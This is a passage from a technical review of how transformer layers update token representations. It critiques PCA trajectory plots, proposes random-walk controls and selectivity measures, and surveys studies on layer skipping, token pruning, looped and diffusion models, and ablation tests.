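### Paths that spread outwards

The plots in *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng and colleagues, 2024) look quite different. They trace every token of a short prompt about the capital of France through the layers of Llama 3 70B, MPT 30B, NeoX 20B and other models. Each token moves outwards in its own direction, most clearly in the second half of the layers.

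Aubry and colleagues fitted the components only to the states after the last layer, so the plot shows the directions that separate these tokens at the end. Early states are also usually much shorter than final ones. As a result, the tokens start close together in this plane and finish far apart almost regardless of what happens in between. This pattern resembles the token-specific change that the account expects from deep layers, but the plot would look almost the same if early layers made large token-specific changes in other directions.

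They also measured how straight the paths are with a line-shape score, computed from the full states. The score rescales each of a token's $L$ updates to length 1, joins them end to end, and divides $L$ by the distance from start to finish. A straight path scores 1, and a path whose updates are all perpendicular scores $\sqrt{L}$, or about 5.7 for 32 layers. Over 1,200 prompts and many models, the average score was 4.25 with trained weights and 6.54 with random weights.

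So training straightens the paths only slightly. In a 32-layer model, a score of 4.25 corresponds to an average cosine of only 0.025 between two updates of the same token. The score also doesn't measure whether different tokens move in the same direction, since straight paths can be parallel or diverge.

### How much of the early layers a pooled plot contains

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) ran Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For the last token of each passage, they recorded the state before the attention part and before the MLP of all 32 layers, then fitted one PCA to all 64,000 states. Early layers needed more components than late layers to reach the same share of variance.

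The result describes how states differ between passages, so it doesn't show that early layers make more varied changes. The updates could still be nearly identical. The result may also be partly an artefact of fitting one PCA to the states from all layers. Fernando and Guitchounts found that the states grow with depth, so late states contribute most of the variance and the components fit them best. Even if early states vary along only a few directions, it could take many of these components to describe them. Fitting a separate PCA to each layer would show whether pooling the layers contributes to the result.

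They also tested whether the model depends on a token's place in the plane. For one prompt, they replaced the state at a given layer with points from a grid in the plane and let the remaining layers run. After replacements at layers 7, 15 and 23, the paths mostly moved back towards the normal path, but after replacements at layer 0 they often ended far from it. The test is less reliable for early layers because a replacement state contains only two coordinates and the average of all layers, which doesn't resemble a normal embedding.

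Principal components fitted to states pooled across layers can miss most of the variance at one layer, even when they keep most of the pooled variance. In *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, Quemy (2026) studied Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. Before pooling, Quemy centred each layer's states and scaled them to the same overall size so that the larger states in late layers could not dominate. In Pythia-160M, 16 components kept 82.7% of the pooled variance but only 12% of the variance of the states entering layer 0, compared with 79% in the middle of the network and 52% at the output.

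These 16 components miss 88% of the initial variation between tokens, so someone who saw only the figure of 82.7% would overestimate how complete they are. A flat plot has only two components, so it can't capture more of that variation than the 16 do. If the first layers change tokens individually along the missing directions, the tokens will seem to stand still or move in parallel, as in layer 0 of the made-up example. The plot would then seem to confirm the account because it left out the evidence against it. Researchers should therefore report, for every layer, the share of variance that a plot keeps in both the states and the updates.

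Quemy's trajectories are also averages rather than the paths of single tokens. For each word in the vocabulary, the study takes 25,000 Wikipedia articles and averages the states at all positions where that word comes next. The path for "flooded" would be an average over every token that comes right before "flooded" in the corpus.

For these averaged paths, a shared translation made up a median of 76% of the squared length of the steps across layers. This is probably the closest published figure to a shared fraction for whole-layer updates. The high median suggests that large shared changes are not confined to the first few layers. But averaging inflates the figure because it cancels differences between contexts and leaves the shared part intact. If the true shared fraction were 0.2, and each path averaged 13 positions with unrelated token-specific parts, the result would also be 0.76.

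Averaging also made the layers look more linear. Multiplying the state by a matrix and adding a fixed vector predicted 57% to 91% of the variance in the averaged steps, depending on the layer. Allowing for non-linear effects improved the prediction only slightly, because they made up about 3% of an averaged step, compared with about 17% of the step for an individual state.

### Smooth curves and the random-walk control

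A smooth curve through the layers looks like the trace of an orderly process, but random steps produce one too. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved this for walks with many more dimensions than steps. Each step is an independent random vector with an average of zero. After $n$ steps, the walk's coordinate along component $k$ at step $t$ is proportional to

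$$\cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right)$$

The first coordinate therefore traces half a cosine wave and the second a full one. Plotted against each other, they form a parabola. The share of variance in component $k$ is

$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

which gives 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. The formula assumes a very long walk, but the shares are almost the same for 25 states, the number in a 24-layer model. A plot of a transformer's path that contains 76% of the variance and shows a clean arc may thus be no different from a plot of random steps.

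Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein recorded the weights of ResNet-50, an image classifier, during training and found that the paths from the middle of training strongly resembled random walks. The network reached 71% accuracy on its test images, but the shape of the paths was not evidence of learning. When a long random walk has a constant drift, the first principal component is the drift, and the remaining components look like those of a random walk without drift.

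The effect extends beyond random walks. Dyer and Kording discuss Maxwell Shinn's finding that PCA turns many kinds of smooth signals into wave-like components, even if the signals don't oscillate. A token's states change gradually with depth when updates are small compared with the states, so PCA can produce the same misleading waves from them.

A trajectory plot therefore needs a random-walk control:

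1. Keep each token's starting state and the length of each of its updates.
2. Replace the direction of every update with a random one, drawn separately for each token and layer.
3. Put the resulting paths through the same PCA, with the same pooling and centring.
4. Repeat with one random direction per layer, shared by all tokens.

The last step is needed because the curves would form a smooth, parallel bundle even if each layer just added the same arbitrary vector to every token. Only features of the real plot that neither control reproduces are evidence of something more specific. A model with random weights is a useful additional control, but it can't replace these two because its updates have different lengths.

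Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, give an example where full-width measurements help interpret a curve. They trained a 12-layer model in which layer 4, layers 5 and 6 as a pair, and layer 7 each run several times in a loop before passing their result on. For each text, they fitted PCA to all its states. The paths made tight arcs within a loop and larger jumps between loops.

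In the full state space, the steps within a loop shrank quickly over the first 5 to 10 repetitions. In later training checkpoints, successive steps had cosines of about 0.5 to 0.65, while random steps in so many dimensions would have cosines near 0. The arcs are therefore probably not just a random-walk effect. The jumps between loops were also much longer than the average step within a loop, though the random noise the model injects at the start of each loop may contribute to them.

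Pappone and colleagues call the jumps coarse and the loop steps fine based on the size of the movement. The fine steps come from repeating the same layers, so the pattern doesn't imply that early layers are coarse and deep layers fine. Their measurements are averages over tokens, so they can't support any conclusion about selectivity either.

### Related prompts that converge

In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) used PCA only for plots and computed all their measures from the full states. They ran 150 short prompts through GPT-2, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-1.5B and generally averaged the states over each prompt's tokens. Thirty of the prompts were about animals, vehicles or emotions. To see whether related prompts converge, they scaled all states to length 1, then subtracted the average distance between prompts in the same category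 from the average distance between prompts in different categories.

The result was near zero in early layers and rose from about the middle of each model. It peaked at 0.41 in GPT-2, 0.58 in TinyLlama and 0.53 in Qwen2.5, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 with randomly assigned categories. So the models seem to group related prompts in their later layers.

When states are averaged over a prompt's tokens, each step of the path is the average update for that prompt, which is the shared part of the update. The study therefore can't detect token-specific changes that cancel in the average, but it shows that the shared part of deep updates carries information about the topic. This is some evidence against the idea that shared change is an early and general phase. Deep layers could still update tokens selectively, since large changes to a few tokens would also change the average.

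The plots are less informative than the numbers because Pandey and colleagues fitted PCA to the layer 0 states and reused those components for all later layers. Prompts may therefore seem to converge in a plot while moving apart along directions that later layers introduce, which the plot can't show.

Some of the study's other results need more caution. The average angle between successive steps was 15 to 48 degrees for the kinds of prompt compared. Patrawala and colleagues, however, found that adjacent updates partly oppose each other in most model families, so the angles between them exceed 90 degrees. Averaging over tokens may explain some of the gap, but the gap is large. The study also reports that ambiguous words such as "bank" separate by context from about a fifth of the way through the model. The plot's caption refers to "mock data", so this result should be replicated before anyone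 relies on it.

The study's shuffled-layer control also cannot rule out a random walk. It puts the states in random order, which breaks up any gradual path, so a random walk would differ from its shuffled version just as a transformer's path does. Shuffling the updates and adding them up again would better test whether their order matters.

### Which predictions a plot can support

Projecting a vector onto two principal components can shorten it but never lengthen it, so a trajectory plot may hide some of the difference between two updates. These plots are therefore better for finding differences between updates than for showing that there are none.

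Early steps that clearly diverge in the plot are evidence against the common-direction prediction, because the updates must also differ in the full space. Parallel early steps are weaker evidence for it, since the updates may differ outside the plane. They support it reasonably well if the plot keeps the layer averages, contains most of the squared length of the early updates, and looks different from both random-walk controls. The steps should also be less parallel in deep layers. Even then, the shared fraction measures the same thing more directly, so the plot is mainly an illustration.

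A plot can provide half of the evidence for selectivity. If a few tokens take long steps in a deep layer, those tokens did change a lot, at least in absolute terms. But tokens that seem to stand still may have moved along directions the plot leaves out, so the plot can't establish that the layer left them nearly unchanged. Sink tokens can also distort the plot, because a single very long state can determine the first component and compress all the other tokens into a small area. Plots that follow one token per text, or an average over tokens, can't test selectivity at all.

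PCA can't support the coarse-to-fine prediction because it finds directions of high variance without showing whether they represent general or detailed information. A token's path could have large steps followed by small ones even if the model computed the details first.

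## Counting the tokens that a layer changes

To test the selectivity prediction without the blind spots of a plot, a researcher can measure the length of each full update vector. For position $t$ in layer $l$, divide the length of the update by the length of the incoming state:

$$r_{l,t} = \frac{\|\Delta_{l,t}\|}{\|h_{l,t}\|}$$

The *relative update size* is the length of a token's update divided by the length of its state. The *update fraction* is the share of the $T$ positions where this ratio exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.25, a token counts as changed if its update is more than a quarter as long as its state.

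A second measure does without a threshold. Write $e_t = \|\Delta_{l,t}\|^2$ for the squared length of the update at position $t$. The *concentration value* is

$$K = \frac{\left(\sum_t e_t\right)^2}{T\,\sum_t e_t^2}$$

$K$ is 1 if all updates are equally long and $1/T$ if only one token changes, so low values mean strong concentration. If a layer changes 30% of the tokens by equal amounts and does not change the rest, $K$ is 0.3. In general, $K = 1/(1 + c^2)$, where $c$ is the standard deviation of the squared update lengths divided by their mean.

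Here are both measures for the toy layers A, B and C from the section on splitting updates, if all incoming states have length 2:

| Layer | Relative update sizes | Update fraction at 0.25 | $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.45, 0.55, 0.50 | 100% | 0.982 |
| B | 0, 0, 1.00, 0.10 | 25% | 0.255 |
| C | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 100% | 1 |

Layer B is the selective one. Layers A and C get almost the same values because neither measure uses directions, so the shared fraction is needed to tell them apart.

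### Thresholds and growing states

Every token in layer C has a relative update size of exactly 0.5, so the layer's update fraction is 100% at a threshold of 0.49 and 0% at 0.5. Layer B's fraction is 50% at a threshold of 0.05 and 25% at 0.25. A single threshold can exaggerate a small difference between layers or hide a large one, so plotting each layer's update fraction against the threshold is better.

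The length of the incoming states matters just as much. Suppose that the toy layers make the same updates deeper in a model, where the states are longer:

| Length of incoming states | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 25% | 100% |
| 4 | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 25% | 0% |

With states of length 4, layer A seems to pick out half of the tokens, even though its four updates are nearly identical. States usually get longer with depth, so the update fraction can fall from early to deep layers even if no layer is selective. $K$ doesn't have this problem because it doesn't depend on the states. A falling update fraction is good evidence for selectivity only if $K$ falls too.

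Small updates can also add up. If ten updates are each a tenth as long as the original state, each stays below a threshold of 0.25. Their sum is 0.32 times as long as the original state if they are at right angles to one another, and as long as that state if they point the same way. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) reports that, in language models given 1,000 stretches of web text with 1,024 tokens each, adjacent states were very similar but the changes accumulated over depth. Changed tokens are therefore worth counting over blocks of several layers as well as over single layers.

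Published work often reports angles instead of lengths. An update must be at least $\sin\theta$ times as long as the state to turn it by an angle $\theta$ of up to 90 degrees. A token that turns by more than 14.5 degrees therefore has a relative update size above 0.25. An update parallel to the state can be long without turning it, so the fraction of tokens that turn by more than 14.5 degrees is only a lower bound on the update fraction.

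### The nearest thing to a direct test

No published study seems to have used an update fraction to test directly whether early layers make shared corrections and deep layers edit a few tokens.

Some papers do assign roles to layers by depth, but not always in the account's coarse-to-fine order. *LIG* (2026) estimates how much each token's state contributes to every state in the next layer. In its one worked example, the contributions come mostly from a token and its neighbours in layer 0, and from the whole sentence in layers 9 to 11, which is closer to fine-to-coarse. But the paper doesn't quantify this pattern, and the pattern concerns where information comes from rather than how many tokens change.

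The most relevant measurements are in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, which ran Pythia-410M on 4,800 web documents, each cut off at 1,024 tokens. This gave about 2 million token positions. For each position, the study recorded the angle between the states before and after each of the 24 layers.

The first and last layers turned the states by nearly 90 degrees on average. The layers in between turned them by much smaller angles, which were similar from layer to layer. To check whether this was true of individual tokens, the study treated each token's 24 angles as a vector and applied PCA to all 2 million vectors. The tokens formed two clusters. Two idealised tokens, both turning by 90 degrees in the first and last layers, helped to interpret them:

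- The "evenly in the middle" token turns by 0.45 radians, or about 26 degrees, in each of the 22 middle layers.
- The "early stop" token does the same in the first six middle layers, then doesn't turn at all in the next 16.

The cluster around the first pattern contained 99.6% of the tokens, and the cluster around the second contained 0.4%.

A turn of 26 degrees requires a relative update size of at least 0.43. If the tokens in the large cluster are close to the idealised token, the update fraction at a threshold of 0.25 is near 100% in every middle layer. The layers would then change all but a few tokens, which is roughly the reverse of selective editing.

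The exceptions that the researchers checked were the first tokens of documents, so the exceptions don't look like tokens that finished early because they were easy. But they can't all be first tokens, since 0.4% of 2 million tokens is about 8,000 and there were only 4,800 documents.

The last layer fits the account especially poorly. Turning a state by nearly 90 degrees requires an update about as long as the state, or longer, so the last layer changes the average token far more than any middle layer. This may depend on the model family. Other sizes of Pythia and the Qwen-2.5 models gave similar results, but in the OPT models the last layer didn't turn the states by a large angle on average. The two clusters were also harder to separate in OPT, though the smaller one still contained only 1.3% of tokens in OPT-13B.

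The clusters don't rule out some unevenness among the 99.6%. But if half of the tokens received updates twice as long as those of the other half, $K$ would still be 0.74, so selectivity like layer B's would require far larger differences. A more serious limitation is that angles don't measure which changes affect the output. A layer might turn every token by 26 degrees even though only a few of those turns matter to the output.

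In the same data, the average turn in the middle layers shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers, so comparisons between models of different depths need a threshold that shrinks too. If the middle layers of a 24-layer model turn states by 26 degrees, those of a 48-layer model would turn them by about 13. An update at right angles to the state would then have a relative size of 0.23, just under the fixed threshold, and the update fraction could drop from near 100% to 0% even though the deeper model treats its tokens just as evenly.

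The study aimed to choose between theories of what depth is for. In one theory, each layer builds on the previous ones to reach a higher level of abstraction, so simple inputs should stop changing early. The study rejects this theory for most layers, partly because this rarely happens. It favours *ensemble averaging*, in which many layers make similar, imperfect contributions and their errors partly cancel. If so, the depth-dependent part of a model's loss (its prediction error) should be inversely proportional to the number of layers. A fit to about 200 published training results gave an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3, compatible with the predicted 1.

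If that is right, most deep layers repeat similar work on nearly every token instead of acting only on the few that need details. But the evidence is indirect, and according to the study, other mechanisms could produce the same pattern. Groups of layers may still have different roles, as long as the layers within each group do similar work.

Three other results bear on the question:

- The reversals between adjacent layers that Patrawala and colleagues found occur on nearly all tokens in the affected models. This is hard to square with selective updates, except perhaps in the last third of the layers, where the reversals are weaker.
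- In five of the six models in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026), more than half of the tokens settle on their final prediction only in the top quarter of the layers, so the deep layers still affect most tokens.
- Change need not shrink steadily with depth in the first place. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, compared models trained to translate, to predict the next word and to fill in masked words. The difference between consecutive layers fell steadily only in the translation model.

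Voita and colleagues compare the states of two layers by finding the best linear match between them, so a vector that a layer adds to every token does not affect their measure. Their result therefore concerns token-specific change.

### Image patches

In language models that process images along with text, early layers change text tokens much more than image tokens. This contradicts another of the account's predictions, that early layers treat all tokens alike. *LatentLens* (2026) compared each token's state at later layers with its state at the input. For text tokens, the cosine similarity often fell below 0.4 by layer 4, while for image tokens it often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers. The paper attributes the difference to a separate vision encoder, which has already processed the image tokens, so they enter the language model in a form that text tokens reach only after several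 layers.

The vision encoders themselves come closer to editing tokens selectively, but their most concentrated updates go to sink tokens. *Representation Dynamics Reveal Semantic Saliency and Similarity for Visual Token Pruning* reports on the 24-layer encoder of LLaVA-1.5, which cuts an image into 576 patches. The ratio between the largest and the median update peaked sharply in layers 11 and 12 because of a few sink tokens.

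One such token can greatly lower $K$. If 575 patches receive equally long updates and one sink token receives an update ten times as long, $K$ is only 0.07. The sink token barely changes the update fraction. It is therefore best to compute $K$ with and without sinks, as with the shared fraction.

Outside the sink-dominated layers, the study compared the 30% of patches with the longest updates against human annotations of the objects in each photo. These patches covered more of the objects than random patches would, in both fairly early and later layers. Near the output, the large updates shifted towards the background. If "details" means details of the main objects, this shift does not match what the account predicts for the deepest layers.

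The study then used update lengths, together with the directions of the updates and each patch's relevance to the user's question, to decide which patches to keep. Its method, MSDG-Prune, discards the rest before they reach the language model. With 64 of 576 patches, LLaVA-1.5 kept 95.4% of its performance on average. LLaVA-NeXT kept 91.9% with 160 of 2,880 patches, and its input processing time fell from 218 to 28 milliseconds.

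These figures are weaker evidence than they seem that only a few tokens matter, because randomly chosen patches also preserve most of the performance. With about 11% of the patches, Qwen2.5-VL kept 94.1% of its performance on four benchmarks when the full method chose them and 90.0% when they were chosen at random. Most of the performance is therefore retained because many patches are redundant, rather than because update lengths identify the important ones. Lengths from the deepest layers were the least useful. Qwen2.5-VL lost another 3.7 to 5.8 percentage points when the method used the last five updates instead of its usual window.

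*SparseSAM* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied the Segment Anything Model, which outlines objects in images. It measured only the MLP's part of each layer's update. In blocks throughout the encoder, a small share of the patches received large MLP updates and most changed little. The strongly changed patches tended to lie on object boundaries and distinctive textures. This looks much more like meaningful selective editing than the updates to sink tokens do.

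The researchers correlated the size of each patch's MLP update with how much the patch differed from the others. The correlation was 0.64 in layer 1, 0.62 in layer 6, 0.75 in layer 16 and 0.78 in layer 22. The link between distinctive patches and large updates is therefore already substantial in the early layers and becomes somewhat stronger with depth.

SparseSAM uses this by running the MLP on only some patches and reducing the attention computation. At a density of 0.4, which keeps about 40% of the targeted computation, the overlap between predicted and correct outlines fell by 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. At a density of 0.3, it fell by 0.021. The encoder ran about twice as fast.

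The small loss doesn't show that each layer picks its own few tokens, because SparseSAM ranks patches once, by local contrast in the first layer, and uses the same ranking throughout. The loss may also be small because the part of the model that draws the outlines tolerates errors. In a separate experiment, Tran and colleagues grouped 4,096 patch states into 128 clusters and replaced each state with its cluster's average. The model retained 93% of its accuracy on one dataset.

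### Tokens that stop changing between loops

A looped transformer sends its states through the same layers several times. Yang and Liu (2026), in *FlashLoop*, found that fewer tokens change as the loops go on, and that most of the tokens that change in one loop also changed in the loop before. This sounds very similar to the account, with loops in place of layers.

Yang and Liu use a measure close to the relative update size: the change in a token's state over one whole loop, divided by the length of the new state. FlashLoop runs the first few loops in full, then recomputes only the tokens that changed most in the previous loop and keeps the old states of the others. Yang and Liu chose the smallest share of tokens to recompute that kept the error in the states below 5% on 128 text sequences.

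| Model | Prompt tokens recomputed | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 25% in loop 3, 10% in loop 4 | 70.1% | 70.5% | 1.59× |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 25% in loop 3, 10% in loop 4 | 67.1% | 66.2% | 1.59× |
| Ouro-2.6B | 20% in loop 3, 8% in loop 4 | 71.2% | 71.1% | 1.64× |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 20% in loop 3, 8% in loop 4 | 72.6% | 72.2% | 1.64× |
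| Huginn-3.5B | from 90% in loop 5 to 20% in loop 32 | 42.6% | 42.8% | 1.52× |

Across all loops, the method skips about 40% of prompt tokens' passes through the loop. The accuracy and speed figures also include two other savings, in attention and in memory. Some losses are larger than the average, such as Ouro-2.6B-Thinking's drop from 59.0% to 55.6% on a set of mathematics problems. For Ouro-1.4B, Yang and Liu tested the savings separately on three benchmarks. Recomputing fewer tokens lowered the average from 68.9% to 68.6%, still slightly above the original model's 68.2%.

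But a token that barely changes over a loop may change a lot within it. If each loop passes its states directly to the next, the change over a loop is the sum of the layer updates inside it:

$$h^{(r)} - h^{(r-1)} = \Delta_0 + \Delta_1 + \dots + \Delta_{L-1}$$

Suppose the loop has two layers, and the first adds (3, 0) to a token and the second adds (−3, 0). FlashLoop would treat this token as finished, but counting by layer would show that both layers changed it.

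Another reason tokens stop changing between loops is that every loop uses the same weights. If a loop leaves a token's state and the states around it unchanged, the next loop will do the same. The next layer of an ordinary transformer has different weights and may change the token a lot. The model of Pappone and colleagues shows this difference, since its states changed by small amounts while a block repeated and by larger amounts when the next block began.

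*Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026), another study of recurrent models, found less difference between tokens. It divided tokens into four groups by frequency, from punctuation to rare words, and measured how much each pass reduced the prediction error. After the third pass, further gains were below 4% in every group. Before that, the easy tokens improved faster, with error falling by 49% for punctuation and single bytes in one early step, compared with 23% to 28% for the other groups. These are group averages, so a few tokens in each group could still be changing, which would be consistent with FlashLoop.

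### Tokens that stop changing between denoising steps

A masked diffusion language model starts with a fully masked response and fills it in over many steps. Each step runs the whole text through all the layers again. Lee, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *DyLLM*, looked for tokens whose computation barely changes from one step to the next. For each token and layer, they compared the output of the attention heads, before its final projection, with the same vector from the previous step. A token counted as changed if the cosine similarity between the two vectors fell below a threshold.

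In the 32-layer model LLaDA, most tokens had a similarity close to 1 at every depth. The shallow layers changed the fewest tokens, and the number rose over about the first three-quarters of the layers before falling. This seems at first to contradict the account, which predicts that deep layers change the fewest tokens.

However, the comparison measures how much a layer's output differs between steps, not how much the layer changes a state. If layer 3 adds the same large vector to a token at every step, the token can look stable in layer 3. The rise with depth also has an ordinary explanation. Only the newly filled positions have different input embeddings between two steps, and attention spreads the effects of these differences to more tokens in each successive layer. The pattern therefore doesn't count against the account, just as the sparse tokens in looped models don't support it.

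DyLLM saves computation by running the MLP only on changed tokens. Stable tokens still receive an update, but it reuses the MLP output from the previous step. DyLLM also approximates part of the attention computation. With a threshold of 0.99, which corresponds to a turn of about 8 degrees, LLaDA generated text 5.1 to 7.6 times as fast as the original implementation. Dream, a similar model, ran 7.0 to 9.6 times as fast with a threshold of 0.995.

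Accuracy on four benchmarks changed by between −0.9 and +6.2 percentage points. The gains were largest on mathematics problems, where Dream's accuracy rose from 37.6% to 43.8%. A gain that large means that many answers changed, so skipping the computation did have an effect. Lee and colleagues suggest that the shortcut removes noise that irrelevant tokens add through attention. They also found that accuracy generally declines as the threshold falls, because errors build up from step to step.

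*On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares adjacent layers by counting the tokens whose predicted word goes from wrong to right and those whose predicted word goes from right to wrong. In the later layers, the rate of corrections rises more strongly than the rate of new errors. This fits the idea that late layers refine predictions. However, the number of changed predictions can differ greatly from the number of changed states, because a tiny update can change the prediction when two words are almost tied, while a large one may leave a confident prediction unchanged.

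### Models that learn to skip layers

All of these shortcuts apply to models trained to process every token in full. A model can also learn which tokens to update. *Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers* (2026) multiplies each token's update by $1 - p$, where a small added network computes $p$, between 0 and 1, from the token's state. The average of $1 - p$ over all tokens is the layer's "mean active fraction", which is similar to the update fraction but learned.

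Without an incentive to save computation, $p$ stayed near 0 and nearly every token received its full update. The model began to skip updates only when training penalized using too much depth. This suggests that transformers don't tend to leave most tokens unchanged by default, although the added networks may also have stayed near their initial behavior because training gave them too little incentive to change.

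Two older studies give conflicting evidence on whether the token matters for skipping layers. In *Learning to Skip for Language Modeling* (2023), a 12-layer model learned which layers to use for each token. On 500 trivia questions, the model skipped the most layers for tokens such as "and", "to" and "ing", and fewer for "Paris" and "No". Learned skipping also gave better predictions than random skipping with the same amount of computation.

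*Dynamic layer selection in decoder-only transformers* (2024) used a stricter comparison. One version of its skipping mechanism took the token's state as input, and the other took the same fixed input for every token. The two performed about equally well and skipped each layer about equally often, so what the mechanism learned depended more on the layer than on the token. A mechanism could beat random skipping in the same way, by learning which layers are dispensable for all tokens. The difference between "and" and "Paris" does suggest that some models treat tokens differently, but the total number of skipped layers doesn't show whether "and" skips the deep ones, as the account would require.

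## Testing which part of an update the model needs

An update's length does not determine whether it changes the prediction. Suppose states have two entries and the unembedding uses only the first, so that the model predicts "flooded" when this entry is positive and "collapsed" when it is negative. Leaving normalisation aside, adding (0, 3) to the final state (0.1, 5) has no effect on the prediction. Adding (−0.2, 0) changes it to "collapsed", although this update is only a fifteenth as long.

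The directions that matter are much harder to identify in earlier layers, because every later layer applies its own matrices to the state. The tests below therefore alter some updates, run the remaining layers and compare the output.

### Edits that lengthen or turn the state

He et al. split each update into a part parallel to the token's state and a part perpendicular to it, and also tested how well models work without each part. They edited every layer of Qwen3-1.7B at once and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction error. Perplexity rose by tens of thousands without the perpendicular part of the attention updates, and by millions without the perpendicular part of the MLP updates. Removing the parallel parts harmed the model far less.

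This difference is less surprising than it looks, because a parallel update only changes the state's length, and normalisation removes that change from the copy passed to the next layer. If attention could add only parallel updates, it could add hardly any information about "river" to the state of "bank", so almost any transformer would fail. Editing one layer at a time would be more informative.

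The edits also don't separate shared from token-specific change, because two tokens can share the update (1, 0) when it is parallel to one token's state, (2, 0), and perpendicular to the other's, (0, 2).

The study provides good evidence that size is a poor guide to importance. He and colleagues removed parallel parts from attention in two ways. One edit removed the part of attention's output parallel to the token's state. The other worked inside attention, which computes vectors called values from the tokens' states and then averages them. This edit removed the part of what a token gathers from other tokens that was parallel to the token's own value.

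| Edit in all layers | Change in attention output, Qwen3-0.6B | Average accuracy, Qwen3-1.7B | Average accuracy, Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 61.6% | 73.4% |
| remove the part parallel to the state | 25% | 59.2% | 70.7% |
| remove the part parallel to the token's own value | 49% | 60.1% | 73.3% |

The edit that changed the attention output nearly twice as much reduced accuracy less. The comparison isn't exact, because the sizes come from a smaller model than the accuracies and the state edit had its own baseline run. But a 2.6-point gap in the larger model would be odd if the size of a change determined its effect.

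### Which edits test the account

To measure the effect of an edit, let $p$ be the model's normal next-token distribution at some position and $q$ the distribution after the edit. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where $i$ runs over the vocabulary. It is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows as $q$ gives less probability to words that are likely under $p$. Suppose the normal model gives "flooded" a probability of 0.7, "collapsed" 0.2 and "closed" 0.1. If an edit changes these to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.09, even though the top word is the same. If it swaps the probabilities of "flooded" and "collapsed", the divergence is 0.63.

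Four edits, applied to one layer at a time, would test the common-direction and selectivity predictions:

| What each token receives | Predicted damage in early layers | Predicted damage in deep layers |
|---|---|---|
| the layer's average update | small | large at a few positions |
| its own update minus the average | large | small |
| no update | large | large at a few positions |
| its own update if it is among the 10% with the largest relative size, otherwise none | large | small |

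The last edit needs to be compared with one in which a random 10% of tokens keep their updates. For all four edits, we need to measure the divergence at each position as well as the average, because severe damage to one token in fifty can go unnoticed in an average.

If replacing each token's update in an early layer with the average update does serious damage, the model needs the token-specific part. The account would then be wrong about what matters in that layer, even if the shared fraction is 0.9. If subtracting the average from each update does no damage, the model can do without the shared part there. If both edits do damage, the model needs both parts. If neither does, other layers may be making up for the loss, and the test is inconclusive.

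Removing the average may damage predictions even if it carries no information about the text, because later layers learned to work with that vector present. A simple check is to replace each text's average with the average from another text. If the predictions barely change, the shared part works like a fixed offset.

**Choosing the average.** Mean ablation is a common method that replaces a component's output with its average. The account needs an average over both inputs and positions, but published versions usually use a different one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) and *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) average over inputs at each position separately, so the replacement still contains whatever is typical of that position.

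Averaging by position also has a problem when texts differ in length. At the last position of the longest text, the average is just that text's own vector, because no other text reaches that position. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* avoids this in its own method by using one constant for all positions from the end of the shortest text onwards.

Setting a component's output to zero removes the shared part of its update, which replacing the output with its average would keep. Later layers may then receive inputs unlike those they normally handle, so removing even an irrelevant component can disrupt them. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) tried both methods while cutting models down to the components that a task needs. It had to keep more components to maintain performance when it used zeros.

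Any difference between the results of the two methods comes entirely from the average. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) applied both methods to small sets of units, the individual numbers inside a model, and compared the losses in accuracy on grammar tests. The losses had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999 in models such as Llama and Mistral, where the averages were almost zero, but 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, where the averages often differed clearly from zero. The GPT-2 result agrees with the common direction that Jorgensen and colleagues found in that model's attention outputs. The tests covered only selected units, so they don't show how large the average of a whole layer's update is.

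### Replacing states with an average over contexts

No published study seems to have replaced whole-layer updates with their average over tokens. The closest is probably an experiment on arithmetic by Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*. For a prompt such as "42 + 20 − 15 =", they replaced the state of every token after the first few layers with an average:

$$\tilde h_{l,t} = \text{average of } h_{l,t} \text{ over prompts with the same token at position } t$$

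The state of "20" becomes its average over prompts that have "20" in the same position but different numbers around it. This average keeps what the early layers usually do to "20" in a sum of this kind, but contains no information about 42 or 15.

Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, could still add three numbers when the averages replaced the first 15 layers, but its performance collapsed when they replaced 16. Mamidanna and colleagues also restricted attention so that every token except the last could attend only to itself and the start marker, and the last token could attend to the others in only two layers. The model still correctly answered 99.5% of the problems it normally gets right.

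So for this task, the model doesn't need the context-specific part of the updates in almost half of its layers, but it does need some of what those layers do. Performance collapsed when Mamidanna and colleagues copied the embeddings straight past those layers, or let each token attend only to itself there. This resembles general processing followed by specific processing, but it doesn't support the common-direction prediction, because the average state of "20" can differ from that of "42" in every entry. Replacing each state with the token's embedding plus one common vector might have ruined the answers.

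The deep layers look highly selective here because only the last token needs information from the others, but this is partly a result of the set-up. The answer comes from the final state of the last token, so changes to other tokens affect the answer only if the last token attends to them in a later layer. Changes to other tokens in the last layer can't affect it. A fair test of selectivity has to score predictions at every position of ordinary text.

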